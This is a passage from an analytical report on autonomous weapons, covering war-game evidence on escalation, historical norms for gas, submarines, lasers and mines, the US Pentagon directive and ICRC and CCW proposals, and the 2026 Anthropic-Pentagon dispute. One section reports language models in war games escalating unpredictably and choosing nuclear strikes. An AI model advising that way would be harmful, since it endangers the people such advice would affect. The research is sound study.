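The players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. This signal works only if the opponent can see it, and a weapon in autonomous mode may look exactly like one that a person controls. In the game, China did not react to the fully autonomous missile defenses.

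### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Drones could make crises less dangerous, since no crew dies when one is shot down. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with what he calls comparative war games. National security professionals played versions of a crisis in which the aircraft shot down was either a drone or a crewed plane. He then checked the findings with a survey experiment. Because he changed only that detail between versions, his games can show what caused a difference, which a single game like RAND's cannot.

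Every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, while no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with few teams. For example, if four teams had played each version and the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the four teams that retaliated were all ones that had lost a crewed aircraft would be 1 in 70.

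Lin-Greenberg has since developed the argument in a book. Drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, because a government can now send or shoot down an aircraft without risking a life. The book discusses the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. A summit meeting collapsed, and the Soviets put the captured pilot on trial, which they could not have done if the plane had been a drone.

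Real incidents fit this pattern. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019, when the two countries' relations were already very bad. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a war because the Global Hawk had no crew. President Trump approved strikes on Iran but called them off, saying they might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate to the loss of a drone. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American aircraft flying nearby. In March 2023, a Russian fighter hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and forced it down. The United States protested, published the drone's video and continued its flights.

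Incidents involving crews have usually ended without war too. In 2001, a Chinese pilot died when his plane collided with an American surveillance plane. China held the American crew for 11 days, and the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter. In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber and the pilot was killed. Russia imposed economic sanctions but did not attack Turkey. These governments were more restrained than Lin-Greenberg's teams, so the games may exaggerate how readily leaders retaliate for a lost crew.

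All these drones were attacked, and a remote pilot controlled or supervised each of them. The theory of escalation is mostly about autonomous weapons that attack, which may kill people. In January 2024, an Iran-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. It did not matter to a government whose soldiers had died that the drone had no crew. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that shooting down a swarm on patrol would cause little anger, but they do not suggest the same for a swarm that mistakenly sinks a ship.

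Lin-Greenberg thinks drones limit how far crises escalate but also make governments use force more often, because a leader risks less by sending them. Suppose two rivals have 10 incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 3 percent chance of leading to serious fighting. The expected number of serious clashes is 0.3 a year. If drones reduce the chance to 1 percent but increase the number of incidents to 50, the expected number rises to 0.5. With these chances, drones would reduce the expected number of clashes only if incidents less than tripled.

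RAND's players suggested that uncrewed forces might also be worse than crewed ones at deterring an attack, presumably because an enemy expects retaliation if it kills soldiers. In the game, China was willing to shoot down uncrewed aircraft, and the allies eventually responded by sinking a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg's teams showed restraint after losing one drone, but the allies in RAND's game had also faced a blockade and lost a cargo ship. A government may tolerate the loss of one machine but lose patience after several. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) recommends that militaries keep a significant human presence on the battlefield, because replacing soldiers would make it easier for major powers to start a war. Keeping soldiers there would preserve a reason for caution, but it would also put more people in danger.

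### Language models as players

In some recent war games, language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, have played the governments. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used five models of the time to run simulations with eight invented countries. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. Later that year, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* described a Taiwan crisis game in which an AI was more cautious than people. The AI and a team of people each played the American leadership. The people acted aggressively early on, for example by sending escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, and China backed down. When the AI played, China invaded Taiwan.

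*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly resembled the experts but differed in some individual actions. Those models are now obsolete. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer ones in war games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games.

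Why the models escalated is unclear. One explanation is that their training texts contain a lot of reasoning about nuclear strategy and escalation, and little about how to calm a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks reports three further cases and suggests that a game's objectives matter more than the model's disposition. Payne gave the models specified goals and a menu of moves, while the War on the Rocks games had no set goals and let the models write their own moves. The article acknowledges that its results don't show which of these changes mattered.

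These games test the strategic advice that a language model might give to a president or general, not the behavior of weapons. The software in a loitering munition recognizes targets such as trucks or radars and does not advise on decisions such as whether to invade Taiwan. The results would matter more for autonomous weapons if a military let a language model decide when to release the weapons.

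### Mechanisms and probabilities

A war game can show that a chain of events is plausible and reveal steps that planners had missed. War on the Rocks points out that much of a game's value comes from seeing how and why players make their decisions, especially when they play only once or twice.

War games cannot show how likely escalation is. Their designers begin with a crisis, often because they want to study escalation, and the players know that no one will die. If 12 of 20 games of one scenario ended in war, the 60 percent rate would apply only to those players in that scenario, and nobody would know how often a real crisis would resemble it.

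Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, express the risk that smaller wars add to great-power war as the rate of smaller wars multiplied by three probabilities: that great powers join opposite sides, that the conflict then escalates, and that attempts to calm it fail. They expect autonomous systems to raise the last two probabilities by giving leaders less time and making it harder for them to restrain their allies, but they do not estimate by how much. During the Cold War, no smaller war became a full-scale war between the superpowers, so there is little historical data on which to base an estimate.

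CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that writing about flash wars neglects how AI could help states bargain. For example, if better information helped rivals judge each other's strength, they might settle some disputes without fighting.

Lin-Greenberg's method could directly test whether governments retaliate less when an attack is blamed on software. Every team would lose the same patrol boat and number of sailors. Half would be told that an enemy captain ordered the attack, and half that the enemy blamed its software. If the second group retaliated less, autonomy would be giving governments a way out of a crisis. If both groups retaliated equally, an attack that nobody ordered would be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

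## How first use of a new weapon changes what other states accept

The first use of autonomous weapons may change what states accept in later wars, even if it does not widen the war in which it happens. One prediction is that first use makes a weapon normal, as rivals copy it to avoid falling behind, other governments say little, and objections fade. The opposite prediction is that first use creates a taboo, because the harm horrifies people and they press their governments to outlaw the weapon.

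After a new weapon is first used, states' behavior should show whether it is becoming normal or taboo. If states consider it normal, they admit to using it, and its former critics buy it. If a taboo is forming, users deny what they did or make excuses, and some states give up weapons they already own. States can also copy a weapon before it becomes taboo, in which case the taboo comes too late to protect the people harmed in the meantime.

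### Practice before law

Political scientists call a shared standard of appropriate behavior a *norm*. Most of their research on norms starts with public debate, in which campaigners persuade some governments, those governments persuade others, and a treaty follows. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argues that norms also form earlier and out of public view, while militaries develop, test and use a weapon.

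They distinguish *fundamental norms*, which concern what is morally right, such as protecting civilians, from *procedural norms*, which concern what works well inside an organization, such as acting quickly. Suppose an army finds that its drones lose targets while waiting for approval. It cuts the time for approval to ten seconds and trains its crews accordingly. Its allies adopt the same procedure, and nobody debates whether ten seconds is enough for human judgment. When diplomats later try to define adequate human control, several armies will already be using the ten-second limit and won't want to change it.

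Bode and Huelss see this pattern in American drone strikes. Lawyers disputed their legality, but the strikes became routine, and 75 percent of American voters approved of them in a 2013 poll. This made the strikes harder to challenge, though it did not create customary international law, which requires both widespread practice and a belief that the law allows or demands it. In a later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss argue that air-defense systems have already changed what counts as meaningful human control. For example, the US Army treated Patriot crews as being in control when they had only seconds to judge a symbol on a screen.

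Bode and Huelss expect that once one military adopts autonomous weapons, others will feel pressure to follow. They acknowledge that some procedural norms work against this pressure. Armies are built around control, and the US military has canceled several autonomous weapons programs after spending heavily on them.

The theory is hard to test because it predicts gradual changes in unwritten standards but gives no timescale. The history of older weapons is a cruder test, but its outcomes are clearer.

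### Poison gas

European states agreed in 1899 not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine toward the French and British lines. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reports that the cloud killed or injured 6,000 French soldiers. Britain and France protested, but Germany replied that the agreement covered only projectiles and that its troops had released the gas by hand.

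Britain released its own chlorine at Loos that September. By the end of the war, armies had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. The first effect of using gas was therefore that other states quickly copied it, even those whose governments had called it illegal.

The taboo against using gas came later. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but let states keep it, and many reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but used almost none on the battlefield. Japan used some against China, which could not retaliate with gas.

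Scharre and Lamberth explain this restraint by what armies had learned in the First World War. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and few soldiers with protective gear died from it. Using it again would have brought retaliation without winning a later war. The rule was also simple enough for enemies to settle on "no gas" without talking to each other, whereas the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom.

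### Submarines

The law of naval war required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to bring the merchant crew to safety. A submarine survives by hiding and has no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed these rules in 1914. But after Britain blockaded Germany, the German government announced in February 1915 that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania and killed more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans.

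The American government protested that submarines could not attack merchant ships without violating "rules of fairness, reason, justice, and humanity". Germany limited its attacks for a time but returned to unrestricted attacks in early 1917, and the United States joined the war against it that April. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 restated that submarines had to follow the old rules. On 7 December 1941, within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

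Americans had strongly condemned attacks on merchant ships without warning, but following the rules meant that submarines had to give up concealment, their only protection. Britain had also armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines, so a captain who surfaced to give a warning risked losing his submarine.

American practice then weakened the enforcement of the law. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules of submarine warfare, but they did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific. In a 2017 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bode and Huelss cite submarine warfare as an example of how practice can undermine agreed norms.

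### Blinding lasers and mines

A taboo can form before a weapon is first used. By the early 1990s, several militaries could have built lasers that permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was advertising one in 1995. That year the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban's success partly to its narrow scope. Armies gave up very little because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

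By contrast, most states gave up antipersonnel mines only after decades of use. A 1980 protocol to the CCW required armies to keep mines away from civilians, but many ignored it. Scharre and Lamberth report that by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and that they had killed thousands of civilians. A coalition of campaign groups began calling for a ban in 1992. At a CCW conference in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban, and any member could block a decision. Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a treaty in 1997.

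By 2022 the treaty banning anti-personnel mines had 164 members, and states had removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had given up mines when they did not expect to need them, but in 2025 they announced that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

Bode et al. (2023) think that a state or group of states could start a process for autonomous weapons outside the CCW, similar to the one for mines. The history of mines suggests that this could change the behavior of many countries without binding the ones most likely to fight a major war.

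### What separated the outcomes

| Weapon | Military value | Harm the public saw | Could an enemy detect its use? | Fear of retaliation in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Low against troops with masks | Choking and blinded soldiers | Yes | Strong |
| Submarines attacking merchant ships | High | Drowned passengers and sailors | Usually | Weak for a country with little shipping to lose |
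| Blinding lasers | Limited, with legal substitutes | Almost none before the ban | Probably, from the injuries | Possible |
| Antipersonnel mines | Considerable near a hostile border | Civilians killed and maimed for years | Yes | Weak |

Factors other than visible harm also shaped these cases. Submarine warfare spread even though the deaths of the Lusitania's passengers were known worldwide. States banned blinding lasers when the weapons had almost no victims. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor, and they argue that fear of the enemy's response sustains restraint in wartime more than a treaty's legal status does. However, four well-known cases are not enough to determine how much each factor matters, especially since the factors overlap.

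By these measures, autonomous weapons resemble submarines more than gas. A rule that a person must approve each attack would force a drone to keep a radio link that the enemy can jam, much as a rule requiring warnings forced submarines to surface. Both rules take away the reason for having the weapon. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly contrasts AI's great strategic value with that of chemical weapons, which were unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones. However, a fiber-optic cable or a jam-resistant link can keep a person in charge of some drone attacks, so an army that accepted the approval rule would lose less than a submarine captain did.

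The bombing of cities shows how an accident can end restraint. In 1940 Britain and Germany were bombing military targets in each other's countries but had not deliberately attacked civilians. On 24 August, German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz. Scharre and Lamberth contrast the rule against bombing civilians, which depended on where each bomb fell, with the total ban on gas, which leaders could enforce by keeping it in storage. A rule that allowed autonomous weapons only away from civilians would be more like the bombing rule.

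### What people say in surveys

Public opinion could push governments to accept autonomous weapons or to reject them. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported a survey in which most Americans opposed them. Military personnel, veterans and their families opposed them more strongly than the general public, and active-duty troops opposed them most strongly.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked a version of the same question with added context. Support rose when people considered that foreign powers might be developing the weapons, or that using them could protect American troops. Horowitz told The Colgate Maroon-News, a student newspaper, that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

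The disagreement between Horowitz and Carpenter is partly about law. Under the Martens Clause of 1899, people remain protected by the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners argue that public opposition to autonomous weapons is therefore evidence against their legality. That argument is weaker if the opposition can change when a rival has such weapons. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, disputed that Horowitz's questions measured conscience at all. A person can believe that a weapon is wrong and still want it if the enemy has it, as the British government did with gas. For predicting what governments will do, wanting the weapon may matter more than believing it is wrong.

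Horowitz's result supports the prediction that states will imitate one another, but the survey measured reactions to rivals having the weapons, not to an attack that people had seen. All the respondents were Americans, and the weapon was hypothetical. News of civilian deaths might strengthen opposition to the weapons, or it might make people want to match the country that used them.

A newer survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, examined how three other concerns affect opposition: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that nobody would be responsible for the results, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. It did not vary whether rivals had the weapons, so it does not test Horowitz's finding.

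### Reactions to Libya and Zaporizhzhia

The UN panel that described the Kargu-2 in Libya accused Turkey of breaking an arms embargo by sending it there, a charge that would apply even if a person had steered every drone. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had advertised the drone's autonomy, so this denial suggests that it considered an autonomous attack on people embarrassing rather than normal.

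The denial also meant that governments had no admitted act to condemn or defend. Silence is then hard to interpret, because a government that says nothing may approve of the attack, doubt that it happened, or want to avoid limiting what it can do later.

UN officials were warning about autonomous weapons before the strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in June that the reality the UN had warned about "is now upon us". On 24 August, as news of the strike was spreading, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed their 2023 appeal, saying the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which autonomous weapons could target humans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. By the Ukrainian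 account, this had already happened in the Zaporizhzhia strike, when a drone that chose its own target killed three people.

On 7 September, Türk responded to reports that fully autonomous drones were killing people in Ukraine. He called for a prompt ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, according to the news agency AFP. On 13 November, he again asked states for binding rules, according to Haberler's *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026). The CCW conference held shortly afterwards ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

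These officials condemned the weapons but command no armies. Ukraine publicized the strike while testing its own self-targeting drones and discussing looser rules with drone companies. Ukrainian developers had been working on such drones for years, so Ukraine was not imitating this strike. Its position does resemble Britain's in 1915, when Britain protested against gas and then used it. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

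So far, the reactions fit the prediction of normalization better than the prediction of a taboo, but they are recent. Five months after the gas attack at Ypres, the only visible reaction was imitation, and the Geneva Protocol was still almost ten years away.

### A first use that nobody recognizes

The soldiers at Ypres could see and smell the gas, but a drone looks the same before and after a software update that makes it more autonomous. Bode and Huelss write that many existing weapons are arguably "only a software update away from increasing autonomy". States may therefore never agree on when first use happened.

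Several events could count as the first use of an autonomous weapon, but each is disputed because of the definition, the evidence or both. Homing torpedoes selected among ships in the Second World War, at least by some definitions. Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop, an Israeli loitering munition that can attack by itself, against a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, but the news reports do not establish whether it was operating autonomously or under human control. Later candidates are Libya in 2020, the Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in about 2024, and Zaporizhzhia.

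This uncertainty probably makes it easier for new weapons to become accepted. An army needs only to suspect that a rival has an advantage to pursue a new weapon, while campaigners need an event that people recognize as crossing a line to build opposition to it. Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared that France would use it first. American newspapers had falsely reported that France had a shell that released poison gas, and Scharre and Lamberth think the story may have encouraged the Germans. Rumors about autonomous drones could similarly encourage armies to develop them today.

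Secrecy also limits how much a weapon's first use influences other states. If only one army knows that its drones chose their own targets, that army may change its procedures, but other states have no precedent to cite or copy. That influence begins when the use becomes known, perhaps years later.

Software updates would also make a ban hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth consider letting inspectors examine a weapon's software, but a state could install a different version after they left. States could instead limit features that are visible and hard to change, for example by banning all small armed drones, autonomous or not. That would be much easier to check, but it would also outlaw the human-controlled drones that both sides in Ukraine depend on.

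States could also restrict the chips the weapons need, but this would be difficult. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia used an Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Ukrainian investigators used the drone's missing antenna as evidence that it was autonomous, but requiring every drone to carry an antenna would not help much, because its presence would not prove that anyone had used it to choose the target.

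### Could a careful first user set a good example?

If practice shapes norms, careful practice might improve them. A military could begin with targets such as warships or radars far from civilians, announce when it uses an autonomous mode, and publish its errors. Other states would then have a standard to match, and a state that sent autonomous weapons into a city would look worse by comparison.

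The United States tried to lead in this way in 2022, when it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, which scatter debris in orbit, and said it wanted this to become an international norm. Dozens of states have made the same promise, though Russia and China have not. Scharre and Lamberth also suggest rules about behavior that others can observe, such as how an uncrewed ship should act near a foreign vessel or signal that it is about to use force. A rival could check whether the ship followed such a rule by watching it, without inspecting its software.

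Naval defense guns are probably the best precedent, since other states have long accepted their automatic use against incoming missiles. Supporters of the careful approach can argue that because the guns were used narrowly, states came to accept only that narrow use. Bode and Huelss would answer that the same practice got people used to very brief human supervision, which militaries can then carry over to weapons that search for targets on land.

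German submarine captains were also careful at first, and in 1914 they gave warnings and let crews escape. This did not set a lasting standard, because it became too dangerous once merchant ships fought back. An army that limits autonomous weapons to empty areas will face similar pressure when its enemy moves into towns. Its rivals can also copy the weapon without the limits, which exist mostly in software and orders they cannot see.

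## What governments require and what they have agreed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the limits on them come from the general law of war and each military's own policies. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a military may not use a weapon whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires, and it must cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Neither rule specifies how confident a commander must be about what a weapon will attack when it searches for its own targets, or whether the weapon must be able to receive a cancellation. The United States has not ratified the addition but accepts many of its rules.

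Three texts are more specific. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the US military. In 2021, the ICRC published recommendations for a treaty. In 2023, the CCW's group of government experts agreed on a short set of nonbinding conclusions, and it has since worked on a longer draft.

| | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal | CCW experts' conclusions |
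|---|---|---|---|
| How predictable must the weapon be? | Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as anticipated | Users must be able to sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects | Users must be able to comply with the law of war |
| Who must be able to stop it? | The operator, if the weapon is a supervised one | A human supervisor, in time to matter | Not specified |
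| What happens if the link fails? | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| May it choose people as targets? | Yes, with senior approval | No | Yes, within the law of war |

### How predictable is predictable enough

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where a military uses the weapon, according to Just Security. They added in 2018 that the wording does not require manual control, and that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to launch the weapon.

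American allies use similar phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Human Rights Watch criticized the Pentagon for leaving its own phrase as ambiguous in 2023 as it was in 2012.

The directive's testing rules are more concrete. Testers must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". These rules address several of the reasons behavior in battle is hard to predict, but testers can still try only the decoys and conditions they think of.

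The directive sets no maximum error rate. Officials must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the standard of testing must match the harm a mistake could do. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether, for example, 3,000 trials without an error would be enough for a particular weapon. A senior research official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which are not in the directive.

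If engineers change the software after the main operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using simulations and other automated tools where they can. The changed weapon needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A developer could therefore retrain a model every month on similar data without seeking approval again. The directive does not specify how many new trials each version needs.

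Most of this concerns technical predictability. For operational predictability, the directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Before development begins, senior officials must also verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They might notice that radars sometimes stand on school roofs, but they cannot know about a particular school in a future war, so the commander must judge the risk there on the day.

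The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. "Sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and requiring users to explain a weapon's effects could exclude many weapons that use machine learning, depending on what users have to explain. Wood argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon works, but not why, which is an objection to the stricter reading.

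However, the ICRC also proposes limits that are easier to apply. An autonomous weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and could operate only in places without civilians. A Harpy hunting military radars over open sea would probably meet both limits. Over forty square kilometers of farmland, it would meet the first but not the second. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would violate both, because propane tanks at a gas station are not military by nature and the drone flew over a city. Under the American directive, each case would depend on what officials considered acceptable.

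The CCW experts' 2023 conclusions are closer to existing law. Under them, states must not use these weapons if they cannot do so lawfully, and when necessary should limit the types of target and an operation's duration, area and scale. The experts' later draft, known as the rolling text, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It covers whether users can foresee a weapon's effects and how the weapon can be deactivated. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft.

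### Who must be able to stop the weapon

The directive defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not require this of other autonomous weapons. Every weapon must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but these are little use once a munition is out of contact.

Every weapon must also stay within its limits on time and area. If it cannot complete an attack within them, it must end the attack or get more input from its operator. Like other timers and boundaries, this requirement does not prevent a drone from attacking the wrong object inside its permitted area.

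One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, is more demanding and requires engineers to provide "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." A strict reading would exclude any AI-guided munition that nobody can contact after launch, while an automatic shutdown would satisfy a looser one, even though it catches only the faults that the weapon can detect in itself. The directive does not specify which reading is correct. The principle also applies only to AI, so it might not cover an old-fashioned radar seeker.

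The ICRC's proposal calls for effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". Because it lists supervision as part of a combination of measures, alongside limits on targets, places and duration, it is unclear whether a weapon with very tight limits could operate without a supervisor.

American policy is clearer about who must not be able to stop a weapon than about who must be able to. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule against unapproved changes should help predictability, because a supplier that quietly updated a model would make earlier tests out of date. But suppliers are often the first to discover faults in their software, and they would have to persuade officials to let them fix those faults.

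### When the link fails

Under the 2012 version of the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle was not allowed to select new targets by itself if the vehicle lost contact. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted that version, calls this behavior fail-safe. The 2023 version omits the rule, but this may matter little for approval, because a weapon designed to select new targets after losing contact is autonomous by definition and normally needs senior review.

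The directive still lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, and designers must minimize the consequences of failures. They can choose how, and could let a weapon keep searching within its limits. If a drone loses contact five minutes into a two-hour search, the directive does not require it to stop or ask for input until it can no longer stay within its time and area limits.

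Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law that would preserve a human fail-safe by giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defenses that have to react faster.

Five seconds is very little time. The West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge one aircraft's shape, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, by the British account. The proposal would still prevent a weapon from firing faster than anyone could possibly react. But when the link is down, a five-second wait would achieve nothing unless the weapon also had to hold its fire until someone responded.

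### Exemptions and waivers

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds from this review:

- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they target objects and not people
- Supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again only against objects
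- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are also exempt from the review. All these weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgment.

The first exemption covers the Phalanx and probably the Patriot. Militaries have long experience with such weapons and keep crews nearby, which is a good reason to treat them differently. But most of the well-documented accidents involved these weapons, and limiting the exemption to attacks on objects does not protect the people inside an aircraft that the software misidentifies.

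The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Such a need is most likely during a war, when an enemy is jamming communication links and testers have little time. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. It applies only to the Department of Defense, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

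Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A weapon that searches a town for people could in principle pass the review if senior officials and lawyers were satisfied with it.

### The update ordered in 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered it to review the policy every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version.

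Annual reviews could keep the testing rules up to date with new software or weaken them a little each year. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it fielded weapons faster, compressed testing, or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

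The directive is a policy, so an administration can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. Enacting it would make the requirement harder to remove without clarifying what "appropriate" means. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate draft's prospects as uncertain.

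### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, disputed whether an AI system was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the military, where it was part of the Maven Smart System, which helps analysts find and process possible targets. American forces used Maven in the war with Iran. People were supposed to decide what to attack.

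In January, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military use their AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to control such weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

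The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a company could not decide which lawful uses to allow. The administration then canceled Anthropic's federal contracts and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged these measures in two lawsuits. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

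The June memorandum made the government's position more general by requiring agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, wrote in its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz that observers largely considered this rule a response to the Anthropic dispute. An unsigned article on the site Puresource News reports that the National Security Agency received a waiver to use an Anthropic model.

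A developer's judgment that its own product is not reliable enough deserves some weight. Developers see failures that customers never hear about, and Anthropic lost government business by refusing. But the company did not publish error rates for its models in weapons, and it had other reasons for caution, including its reputation. Its judgment also concerned general-purpose models like Claude as they were in February 2026, so it is of little use in assessing a small image classifier in a loitering munition or a naval gun that identifies missiles by their speed.

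The two sides also disagreed less about reliability than the dispute suggests. The Pentagon was defending its right to decide for itself whether Claude could safely control weapons without human involvement. If it did not want such weapons, it did not need to claim that Claude could. Under the directive, the Pentagon's own testers and senior officials decide whether there is "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, and a supplier's doubts are only one piece of evidence.

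### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The members instead gave the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will then decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

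According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Trump's June memorandum partly explains American policy on military AI. It describes AI as a way to protect soldiers and to make attacks precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, and it accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little human oversight. On this view, a treaty could restrict a military that intends to follow the rules while doing little about rivals that do not.

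Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests and proceed by consensus.

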